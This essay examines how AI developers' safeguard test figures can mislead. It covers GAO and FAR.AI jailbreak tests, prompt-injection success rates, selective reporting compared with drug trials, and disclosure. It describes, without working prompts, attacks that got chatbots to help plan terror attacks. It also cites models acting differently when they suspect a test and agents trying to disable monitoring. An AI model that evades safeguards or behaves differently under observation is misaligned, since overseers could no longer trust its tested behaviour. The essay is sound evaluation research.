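The plans also contained mistakes, including roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have hidden a target, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV. Investigators had assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the rest. The GAO didn't try to determine whether an actual attack would succeed.

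Four successes in four tests show that a persistent person could get past these safeguards in spring 2026, but they are not enough to estimate a failure rate or rank the companies. Anthropic raised both limitations in its response, and the GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results didn't support comparisons.

The companies and the investigators also counted different things. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, the GAO's Kevin Walsh says one company sorted more than 300 of the agency's prompts and counted a third as leading to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to something less harmful than the investigators had asked for. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got the information they wanted. Someone planning an attack would also judge the chatbot by whether it gave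 them the information they wanted.

OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that Astra generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* notes that the company did this assessment itself and that the GAO report contains no independent check of it. According to FedScoop, OpenAI said that three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies and that Astra refused the prompts that led to them. If those three were among the 325, the investigators got what they needed despite a ChatGPT failure rate of 0.9% by OpenAI's own count (author's calculation).

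The replay would still be a fixed test even if somebody had verified it. The investigators chose their later requests after seeing how the old model answered the earlier ones, and they would have tried something else if they had met Astra's refusals. The replay is reasonable evidence that OpenAI has fixed the failures the GAO found, but only a new attempt by the same investigators would show whether Astra can withstand them.

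Anthropic's most important objection was that the GAO hadn't compared the chatbots with ordinary internet searches, so it couldn't say how much the chatbots had helped. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but replied that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. Yet the GAO claimed in its summary that the chatbots produced viable plans from existing information "within hours, rather than weeks or months". Without a controlled comparison, it has no measurement to support the contrast with "weeks or months".

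The investigators got the kind of help that the safeguards were supposed to stop, including some that the safeguards had blocked at first. The safeguards therefore failed in these tests, although Anthropic is right that the tests don't show how much extra danger the chatbots create.

The other objections were mostly about whether the results still apply. All four companies said they had improved their products since the spring. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that it moderates accounts according to risk and considers the paid US accounts the GAO used lower risk than free or foreign ones. If so, a result from one kind of account may not hold for another. Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings, and Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes its request for more detail so that it could reproduce them. The GAO had kept its prompts out of the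 published report so that nobody could copy them.

The GAO's results seem hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's. At the end of June, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the models then available from Anthropic and OpenAI, in tests covering five domains, including explosives. The GAO tested earlier versions, which may explain part of the difference. The two tests also set very different tasks. FAR.AI needed a single fixed attack to work on three-quarters of the requests in a domain, while the GAO's investigators needed one plan and could spend hours changing their approach to get it.

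### Date, version, attacker and effort

A figure for resistance to attack should come with a date, a product version, a description of the attacker and a measure of their effort. Results can differ even between closely related models. With expert-chosen attacks, FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5, so a buyer couldn't safely assume that either model's results applied to the other.

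With these details, FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol would read: "In the week of 13 July 2026, we ran 1,500 fixed attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, 500 of them chosen by an experienced red-teamer, and found no universal jailbreak in five domains." AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone has found a universal jailbreak that gets the same model to help with cyberattacks. That jailbreak would disprove the claim "GPT-5.6 Sol has no universal jailbreaks" but not the full sentence.

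## How a developer's interests can shape its own figures

A developer can report the date, product version and attacker effort for every figure it publishes and still give a flattering picture of its safeguards, because it chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. This can happen without anyone lying, since each choice may be defensible on its own and the people who make it may believe they chose the better test.

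### Six routes to a flattering figure

First, a developer can choose which test results to report. Suppose it has five equally reasonable sets of attack prompts, and its filter's true block rate is 90% on each. With 225 prompts per set, the standard error of each score is 2 percentage points (√(0.9 × 0.1/225) = 0.02). The highest of five independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.163 standard errors above the true value. A developer that reports only its best score will therefore publish about 90 + 1.163 × 2 = 92.3% on average.

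If a developer tests a filter with a 10% failure rate on five test sets and publishes only the best result, the published failure rate averages 7.7%, nearly a quarter lower. With ten sets, it averages 6.9%. If the five sets also differ in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 3 points, it averages about 5.8% (author's calculations). Publishing the average of all five sets avoids this problem.

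A comparison can favour a new model even when nobody chose the test for that purpose. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file so that an AI agent reading it will carry them out. Professional red-teamers had developed the attacks against the previous model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warns that they may not capture weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. The technology news site The Decoder reports a similar admission about Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had compared with Opus 4.6 on some test cases tailored to the older model's weaknesses. Collecting attacks against an existing model is reasonable, but it tends to make the newest model look good.

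A developer can also make its figures look better by choosing when to stop testing. If testers find one jailbreak a week on average, about 37% of weeks will pass without one by chance. A developer that waits for such a week has a 90% chance of getting one within five weeks (author's calculation), and can then end the programme and report that the last week of testing found no jailbreaks. Teams may also stop looking for mistakes sooner when they like the result. The apparent universal jailbreak in Anthropic's 2025 bounty led the researchers to a software error, but an error that made the classifiers look stronger might never have prompted an investigation.

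Developers can also tune a safeguard to the test, most obviously by training on the test prompts. A less obvious way, which requires no test prompts in the training data, is to use the test to choose between versions. If a team tries 20 equally good classifier settings and keeps the one that scores best on a 225-prompt test, a true block rate of 90% will appear as 93.7% on average (author's calculation). Anthropic says it held its browser attacks out of the training of the models it compared, which rules out training on the test but not using it to choose between versions. A fresh set of prompts, used once after the team has finalized the design, rules out both.

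Developers may also leave out some results. A team may drop a test because the prompts seemed badly written, but is more likely to notice bad writing when the score is poor. Readers of a system card rarely know how many tests the developer ran, so nobody can say how common this is for AI safeguards.

Grading leaves room for judgement too. If 1,000 attacks produce 40 clearly harmful answers and 60 borderline ones, the attack success rate is 4% or 10%, depending on whether the team counts the borderline answers as successes. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted in thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, acknowledged that people have "pressures to think" that a messy question should resolve in their favour.

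Anthropic gave another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, access to internal discussions and asked it to review a draft chapter on a new model's alignment. Anthropic repeated the exercise for Opus 4.8 and published the result. The reviewing model found no false statements, but it did find places where the draft could reflect the internal picture more fully. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked how the reviewer would respond to a deliberately unreasonable summary. Without that test, it is hard to know how much weight to give a clean review. thezvi also points out that the model judged only whether the draft matched Anthropic's internal findings, which could themselves be wrong.

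The last route is generous wording, and the Opus 4.8 card has a mild example. Anthropic tested prompt injection against models that operate a computer through its screen, and described Opus 4.8 as broadly "a similar middle ground in robustness" between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. These are the attack success rates with safeguards on and the models' extended thinking enabled:

| | One attempt | 200 attempts |
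|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.61% | 14.29% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.11% | 57.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6.21% | 64.29% |

Opus 4.8 is much closer to the weaker model in both columns, although it is nearer the middle in some of the other settings. For the browser test, Anthropic's summary reports that 0.5% of attempts succeeded with thinking enabled. The accompanying table also shows that at least one attempt succeeded in five of the 129 test environments (3.9%). In both cases, the wording is more favorable to the new model than the table is. Nothing indicates that commercial interest influenced the wording, and any reader can check it because Anthropic published all of these numbers.

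### What happened to the antidepressant trials

Medicine has the best evidence on missing results because drug companies must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a new drug approved. Researchers can therefore compare what the companies found with what they published. In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues did this for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with more than 12,000 patients. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a later review, summarises the results:

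| | Positive according to the FDA | Negative or questionable according to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Published as positive | 37 | 11 |
| Published as not positive | 0 | 3 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 38 | 36 |

Of the 51 antidepressant trials published in journals, 94% appeared positive. In the FDA's files, which also included unpublished trials, only 51% were positive. The drugs' effect also looked 32% larger in the published trials than in the FDA's data.

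The exaggeration varied a lot between drugs. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the effect in the FDA data was 10% smaller than the published effect for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41% smaller for nefazodone. So doctors couldn't have corrected the literature by taking the same percentage off every result, and readers of AI safeguard figures face the same difficulty if they try to correct for self-interest that way.

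Even when a trial was published, its result wasn't always visible. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* follows 105 depression trials, including the original 74. The FDA considered 52 of them negative or questionable, and companies published 25 of those. Ten of the 25 were reported as positive because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or switched which outcome counted as the main one. Another five articles reported the negative result but concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked. Therefore, at most ten of the 52 trials were clearly presented to readers as negative or questionable.

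Companies also combined several trials in one article. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 32 of the 74 original trials had no article of their own, but that 23 of those 32 had appeared in pooled articles. Only 12% of the pooled articles examined the original question of whether the drug worked better than a placebo. One trial of duloxetine contributed to 44 publications.

An AI developer can obscure a weak result by averaging it into a combined score. Anthropic's combined score on its election test is a small example, since there was at most one error to obscure.

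Publication later improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Companies had accurately published all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). The published effect size exceeded the FDA's by 0.05 (0.29 versus 0.24), compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

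Between the two groups of drugs, journals began to require companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 US law required them to report results. These rules probably helped, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and four drugs are too few to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of trial size. The average also hides selective publication of the vilazodone trials. The company behind the drug ran seven trials that met the study's criteria, two positive and five negative, and only the positive ones appeared in journals.

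### Sponsored trials that pass the quality checks

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, collected 75 papers that compared company-funded trials of drugs or medical devices with other trials. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

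| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other funding | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Adequate blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of 100 independently funded trials favoured the product, about 76 of 100 company-funded trials would. Cochrane rated the evidence for this ratio as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

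The blinding result is the most relevant one for AI. Company-funded trials were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment, and the reviewers found no difference in several other standard quality measures. Yet these trials still favoured the sponsor more often. A company can randomise, blind and analyse a trial perfectly and still favour its own drug by comparing it with a weak competitor, or with too low a dose of a good one. Similarly, a developer can run a test without error and still overstate how well a filter works if the jailbreaks in the test are easy to block.

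Part of the 27% may have an innocent explanation. Companies pay for large trials when earlier research suggests a drug will work, so their trials should succeed more often than speculative academic ones. Cochrane concluded that there is an industry bias that standard quality assessments can't explain, but an observational comparison can't show how much of the gap is bias.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found a similar pattern in more recent data from 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry and in 80.1% of those with mixed funding.

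Company money doesn't always inflate the measurements, however. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports larger effects in animal studies without industry sponsorship. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies concluded in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of 28 others. The sample is small and the difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with Cochrane's finding that conclusions match the results less closely in sponsored research. Readers who have the data can correct for this kind of bias by ignoring the conclusions.

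Academic authorship offers only limited protection against sponsor influence. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. They found only one in which academic authors had entered the data without the involvement of the sponsor or a contractor.

### How much of this carries over to AI

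All six routes are open to an AI developer, but the measured effect sizes don't carry over. Readers can't use a risk ratio from drug trials to decide how far to mark down a block rate, and nobody can calculate the equivalent for AI. Turner's team needed a complete list of trials to find the missing ones. AI safeguard tests mostly have no such list, because developers seldom register tests in advance and no regulator receives all the results.

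AI developers may be more tempted than drug companies to report only their best result, because their tests are so quick and easy to run. A large drug trial takes years and needs hundreds of patients, so a company can't run 20 and keep the best. An AI team can run 20 automated tests in an afternoon and adjust the safeguard between them, whereas a drug company can't change the pill halfway through a trial.

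Outsiders can check an AI product much more easily than a drug. Anyone with an account can send prompts to a chatbot the day it launches, but a doctor who doubts an antidepressant trial would need years and a lot of money to repeat it. This access helps most with claims that one counterexample can refute, and less with a figure such as a 95% block rate, which outsiders can dispute only if they know which attacks the developer used.

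### Does disclosing the conflict help?

The usual remedy is to disclose the conflict of interest to readers. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could inspect the jar closely, suggested a value to each participant.

When the advisers earned money for accurate guesses, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high guesses and the guessers didn't know it, the average rose to about $20. When the guessers knew, it rose to about $24. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

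The researchers gave two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate to compensate if they expect their advice to be discounted, or they may feel less obliged to be fair once they have given a warning. Either explanation could apply to a company that labels a figure "internal testing" and then feels free to choose the most favourable result.

Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. Church and Kuang (2009) found that it reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could punish a dishonest adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and more of them avoided it when they would have to disclose it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias where professional norms put the client first.

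An AI developer that tests its own model can't avoid the conflict of interest entirely, but it can have someone else choose the prompts or do the grading. Disclosing the conflict may encourage it to do so. Most readers already assume that the company ran the tests itself, so they would learn more from a list of every test it ran than from a statement of this in the system card.

### What AI developers stand to gain

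Safeguards directly affect revenue. In a reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reprinted, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company's strict biology filters block a significant number of harmless requests and that competitors sometimes advertise their more permissive models to its customers. A developer in that position has a commercial reason to loosen its filter and to find that the looser filter is just as safe.

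Internal thresholds add pressure at release. If a company's own rules bar a model from launching until its safeguards are strong enough, a favourable test result saves the company whatever it would lose by waiting. Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards, and that it probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. In April, Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the company was selling a model it admitted was weaker than the one it was holding back.

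The delay is good evidence that safety concerns can outweigh revenue at Anthropic, at least for a few months. It also shows how much depended on the company's own judgement in June that the safeguards were now good enough. Amodei estimated the cost while defending his company's record as it prepared to sell shares, and outsiders can't check his estimate.

A stock offering gives a developer more to lose from a safety failure or a delayed model, because either can change the share price. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. A year earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that a listing was his company's most likely path, given its need for capital. Large commitments also make delays expensive. Calvin's criticisms included $500 billion in computing deals, which Amodei called ordinary business.

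Employees share in these gains because AI companies commonly pay them partly in equity. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors. The people who write the test prompts and grade the answers may therefore own shares in the company whose product they are testing. Many of them also joined because they worry about AI risks, which may make them harsher graders than outsiders. The stronger motive probably varies from person to person, and no study comparable to the medical ones has measured the net effect on AI safeguard tests.

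### What pushes the other way

A developer that exaggerates may be found out. Jailbreakers compete to break new models within days, and they get more attention if the company has just called its safeguards strong. Liability also discourages exaggeration, especially by a company selling shares, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. This may be one reason Anthropic described its safeguards much more cautiously in its filing than on its launch page.

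Business customers can discourage exaggeration by running their own tests, but they mainly have reason to test for failures that would hurt them. A company that lets an AI agent read its email will suffer if a prompt injection succeeds, so it has good reason to try some attacks before signing a contract. The same company has no reason to test whether the model will help someone culture a virus, and would need specialist knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. Customers are therefore a better check on figures for prompt injection and wrongful refusals than on figures for misuse by terrorists, where an exaggeration could do the most damage.

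Developers sometimes publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 4.7 through the computer's screen succeeded slightly more often with its extra safeguards than without them. With thinking enabled, the success rate for a single attempt was 0.61% with the safeguards and 0.46% without them. After 200 attempts, the rates were 14.29% and 7.14%, which is two of the 14 test cases against one and could easily be chance. Publishing the result still suggests that Anthropic was not determined to hide bad news.

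### Challengers and the 0% figure

People who dispute a developer's figures have interests too. A firm that sells filters against prompt injection gains customers when a model turns out to be vulnerable, and a rival developer gains when a competitor's safeguards look too weak or too strict. A nonprofit can want attention, and FAR.AI overstated what its $58 jailbreak could do in its launch post.

An attack success rate of 0% is an especially attractive target because a single success seems to refute it. Several Claude models have had a 0% result for prompt injection, each under particular conditions:

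| Model | Conditions for 0% | Result under other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200 when operating a graphical interface without safeguards |
| Opus 4.7 | Browser, safeguards on, attacks not adapted to this model | 12.4% of 129 environments, with newer attacks developed against it |
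| Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards on, thinking off | 3.9% of environments with thinking on, 46.5% with thinking and safeguards off |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 2.0% after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan |

The trade publication VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 results, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported those for Opus 5. When Opus 4.7 came out, thezvi noted its perfect browser record, with the caveat that the attacks hadn't yet adapted to the model. Anthropic then had red-teamers develop adapted attacks in more complex environments, and its record was no longer perfect. By the rule of three, even the 0% attack success rate for Opus 5 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios (author's calculation).

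A vendor could break any of these models under the conditions in the last column and truthfully announce that it had broken a model advertised at 0%. The developer's figure would still be correct for the conditions it covered. The vendor would be at fault for ignoring those conditions, or the developer would be if it had left them out of its advertising. To decide which, a reader has to compare the type of task, the safeguards in use, the number of attempts and the model's settings.

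The vendor can skew its figures in the same ways as the developer. It can choose the weakest product setting, stop as soon as an attack works and leave out the hundreds of attempts that failed. A success rate produced this way deserves as much suspicion as the developer's figures.

Others can verify a working attack without trusting the person who found it. If a vendor finds one and shares the prompt and product settings, the developer or an independent tester can run it to see whether it works. Nobody can check a developer's claim that no attack exists in the same way, because failing to find one depends on how hard somebody looked. The vendor's motives therefore matter little in judging whether the attack is real, but they matter a lot in judging any claim about how often it succeeds or how much customers need the vendor's product.

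## What AI developers disclose about their safeguard tests

A reader who wants to check a claim such as "0% attack success" needs to know the test conditions, which usually only the developer can supply. Anthropic publishes more than most developers. The expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave it a B+ for information sharing, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. Anthropic's documents therefore give a good idea of the most an outsider can work out.

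### What is in a system card

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is more than 200 pages long. Its chapter on safeguards covers how the model handles harmful, harmless and ambiguous requests and longer conversations. Another chapter covers the misuse of agents and prompt injection. Anthropic ran every test itself except where it names an outside tester. It names outside testers in the headings for biology, cyber capability and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intended), but in none of the headings in the safeguards chapter. Outsiders seem to have spent more effort testing what the model might do than how well it refuses.

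Anthropic added harder safeguard tests to a system card because its models were nearing the maximum score on the old ones. OpenAI had the same problem by August 2025, when it added a tougher set of requests to the system card for GPT-5. On both the old and new sets, an answer failed if a grading model found content that OpenAI's policies forbid. Harder tests are more informative, but readers can't compare the new scores with old ones unless the developer also runs its earlier models on the new test.

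System cards can change after publication. Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic added a list of corrections to the front of their system card. In three sections, it had mislabelled Fable figures as "Mythos". The two products differ only in their safeguards, so a reader of the first version could have attributed results to the wrong safeguards. Quotations from a system card should therefore identify the version used.

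### Recovering the counts behind a table

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives enough detail for readers to work out the raw counts behind its computer-use test for prompt injection. The test had 14 cases. If attackers made 200 attempts in each, that is 2,800 attempts per model, and the published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of successes. These are the counts with safeguards on and extended thinking enabled (author's calculations):

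| Model | Successful attempts out of 2,800 | Cases with at least one success, out of 14 | Success rate within those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 17 | 2 | 4.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 143 | 8 | 8.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 174 | 9 | 9.7% |

Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 5.11% of attempts overall, but the rate varied widely across the 14 cases. In six cases all 200 attempts failed, while in the other eight about one attempt in 11 succeeded. If every attempt had had a 5.11% chance of success, 200 attempts would have broken practically every case. A business deciding whether to let the model operate its computers would want to know which cases resemble its own work, which it can't learn from the percentages.

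The counts also show that the "200 attempts" column is based on few test cases. Two broken cases out of 14 is compatible with a true rate from 2% to 43%, and eight out of 14 with a rate from 29% to 82% (exact 95% intervals, author's calculations). Readers can calculate these intervals only because the number of cases is public.

### What the Fable 5.2 figures leave open

Readers can learn less from the figures for Fable 5.2. Besides the overall drop of about 55% in blocked requests, Help Net Security reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these two categories account for all the blocks, and c is the share of Fable 5.1's blocks that concerned cybersecurity, then 0.60c + 0.40(1 − c) = 0.55, which makes c about three-quarters. If Anthropic rounded each figure to the nearest five points, however, the true share could be anywhere from half to all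 (author's calculations).

Based on the split, a biologist should expect a smaller improvement than the headline suggests. But the number of harmful requests the new filter misses can't be calculated from these three percentages. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model before release. Fable and Mythos share that model, so testing it isn't the same as testing the filters that distinguish Fable from Mythos.

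### Verdicts and redactions in risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the company's models and safeguards together. For known chemical and biological weapons, its summary table lists the safeguards on Anthropic's more capable models: real-time classifiers, which the company assesses through bug bounties and other red-teaming; fixes for the jailbreaks it finds; manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers; searches for widely available universal jailbreaks; and controls against model theft. Anthropic rates the remaining risk as "very low but not negligible".

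The summary states which protections exist and how Anthropic assesses them. It doesn't give a block rate, a number of jailbreaks or a probability for "very low", so readers can't work out how much worse the classifiers would have to perform before the rating changed. The report covers the evidence on universal jailbreaks in more detail later, but the rating is still the company's judgement.

Some of the evidence is secret, including an appendix of the February report that Anthropic redacted completely. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on what the company redacts and another on evaluating the automated systems that review its staff's use of its models. Some secrecy is reasonable, but the need for it rarely justifies withholding a sample size.

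### Results with and without safeguards

Suppose model A gives usable answers to 80% of dangerous questions without safeguards, and model B to 5%. With safeguards, both figures are 4%. If a developer publishes only the results with safeguards, the two models look equally safe, although someone who bypasses the safeguards would get far more usable answers from model A. If it publishes only the results without safeguards, readers can't tell whether model A's safeguards reduce that 80% figure.

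Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argued for this reason that developers should publish both. They tested four models that are now old. On weapons-related chemistry questions, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other three models each complied with fewer than 15%.

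Together, the chemistry scores and compliance rates show that o1 could provide dangerous information but usually didn't, whereas GPT-4o was equally capable of providing it and often did. The chemistry scores alone would have put the two models in the same group, and the compliance rates alone would have grouped o1 with two models that scored much lower in chemistry.

The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They chose their cut-offs for a worrying result, 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, only as illustrations. I think the study demonstrates the method but doesn't support the statement that GPT-4o presented "a serious safety concern", since a model can answer chemistry questions correctly and still give poor guidance on making a weapon.

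Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports and found that OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and had not published results with safeguards on.

Anthropic has since answered much of this criticism. In the Opus 4.6 card, it describes its "helpful-only" versions as having safeguards and other harmlessness training removed, and it also reports safeguard tests on the released model. But readers still can't simply subtract one result from the other. For many dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic reports the highest score among versions from the training process. This is the cautious choice for judging danger, but the two results may come from different versions of the model.

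The Opus 5.5 card has a similar gap. Anthropic measured how well a helpful-only version could run a simulated influence campaign, but it tested the normal version's refusals of malicious computer tasks without the live product's extra safeguards. The prompt-injection tables come closest to what Bowen and colleagues asked for, because Anthropic ran the same test with and without the added safeguards and published both rates.

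### Do the results support the conclusions?

A developer can publish all its test results without explaining why it considers a model safe. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) criticizes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for leaving out this explanation. It covers tests of dangerous capabilities, but developers use those tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

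OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model, which did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that o3 was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't explain how it reached that conclusion from the scores. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human scores for comparison. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4 fell below its threshold for strong biological safeguards, but mostly didn't explain what the cut-offs on its tests meant.

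In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed Sonnet 4 as the most capable of its models under the lighter set of protections. This widely used model's level of protection therefore still depended on a 2025 judgement that the company had not explained.

Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimate what their models can do because they test them badly. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. When Google DeepMind recalculated a score on AI research tasks to allow several attempts, it rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he chose these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how large the typical error is. A reader of his post replied that high thresholds are defensible because such tests leave out the long-term memory that real projects require.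 This may be right, but a company that relies on that argument should make it in its report.

Later cards explain more. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 wasn't capable of helping with novel biological weapons because it still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out an earlier model, and these limited its ability to replace scarce experts. Outsiders can dispute this reasoning, but it doesn't set a threshold, which thezvi was still asking for in November.

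Numerical thresholds can also stop being useful. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores below which the company could easily rule out the next level of autonomy risk. Anthropic then relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research job. The company openly disclosed this change in the model's system card, but the employees were judging whether their own company's product had reached a threshold that would bring stricter requirements.

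When Anthropic set a numerical threshold, outsiders could dispute its claims about whether it had been met. One of the company's thresholds is AI doubling the pace of its own research. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that it believed internal use of the model didn't have that effect. thezvi objected that the company couldn't rule this out, citing an estimate of 1.88 times the normal pace (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28), although part of his evidence concerned a later internal model. The day after the release, Anthropic updated its prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If a developer set a comparable threshold for safeguards, such as a maximum miss rate on a named test, readers could hold it to its claims about filters.

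Another problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let that affect a substantive choice, in 43% of automated audit conversations. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic discloses the problem and says it makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. cheema objects that the model's card gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaves better or worse as a result, or by how much.

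A model may refuse more reliably when it suspects a test, in which case a published refusal score would overstate what refusal training achieves in real use. A separate classifier doesn't depend on the main model's suspicions in this way. Anthropic's researchers suppressed Opus 4.6's internal signs of test awareness and then ran behavioural audits on the model. Using the same method with harmful requests would show how far a refusal score depends on the model's suspicion.

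### Comparing the developers

Bowen and colleagues' review and the Future of Life Institute's index together cover the main developers:

| Developer | Results published in the 2025 review | Risk assessment grade, July 2026 | Returned the institute's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | With and without safeguards (o1) | C+ | Yes |
| Anthropic | Without safeguards only (Claude 3.5) | C+ | Yes |
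| Google | With safeguards only (Gemini 1.5) | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | A general statement, no results (Llama 3.1) | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | Not covered | D- | No |
| Alibaba | Basic results with safeguards (Qwen-2.5) | F | No |
| DeepSeek | None (R1) | F | No |

The column from the 2025 review describes models that the companies have long since replaced. More recently, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that Google publishes separate assessments of content safety and advanced capabilities for its Gemini models. It also described an October 2026 OpenAI publication on systems that monitor AI agents. OpenAI tested these systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which agents tried to disable the monitoring.

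Seven AI and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the index. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, six days before Fable 5 came out, so the grades don't cover the newer cards. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute published only the average. Readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed that Anthropic (2.66 out of 4.3) was ahead of OpenAI (2.28), or whether one or two harsh graders account for the gap.

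The risk assessment grade covers areas such as bug bounties, outside testing and independent review. A good grade means that a company tests sensibly, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the company's filters stop. The information sharing grade is even less related to how well the filters work. Judging by their titles, none of its ten indicators covers whether a company publishes the number of test cases, the definition of failure or the grader's error rate. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire, and another is whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised.

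The index is also partly self-reported. The questionnaire had 34 questions, including 16 about whistleblowing and six about outside testing before release. The five companies that returned it ranked above the four that didn't. This may be because more careful companies are more willing to answer, but a company can also use the questionnaire to supply evidence it hasn't published elsewhere, and it gets some credit for answering at all. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that returned the form, scored 0.88 and Alibaba, which didn't, scored 0.87, so I wouldn't treat their order as meaningful.

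### Scoring what companies promise

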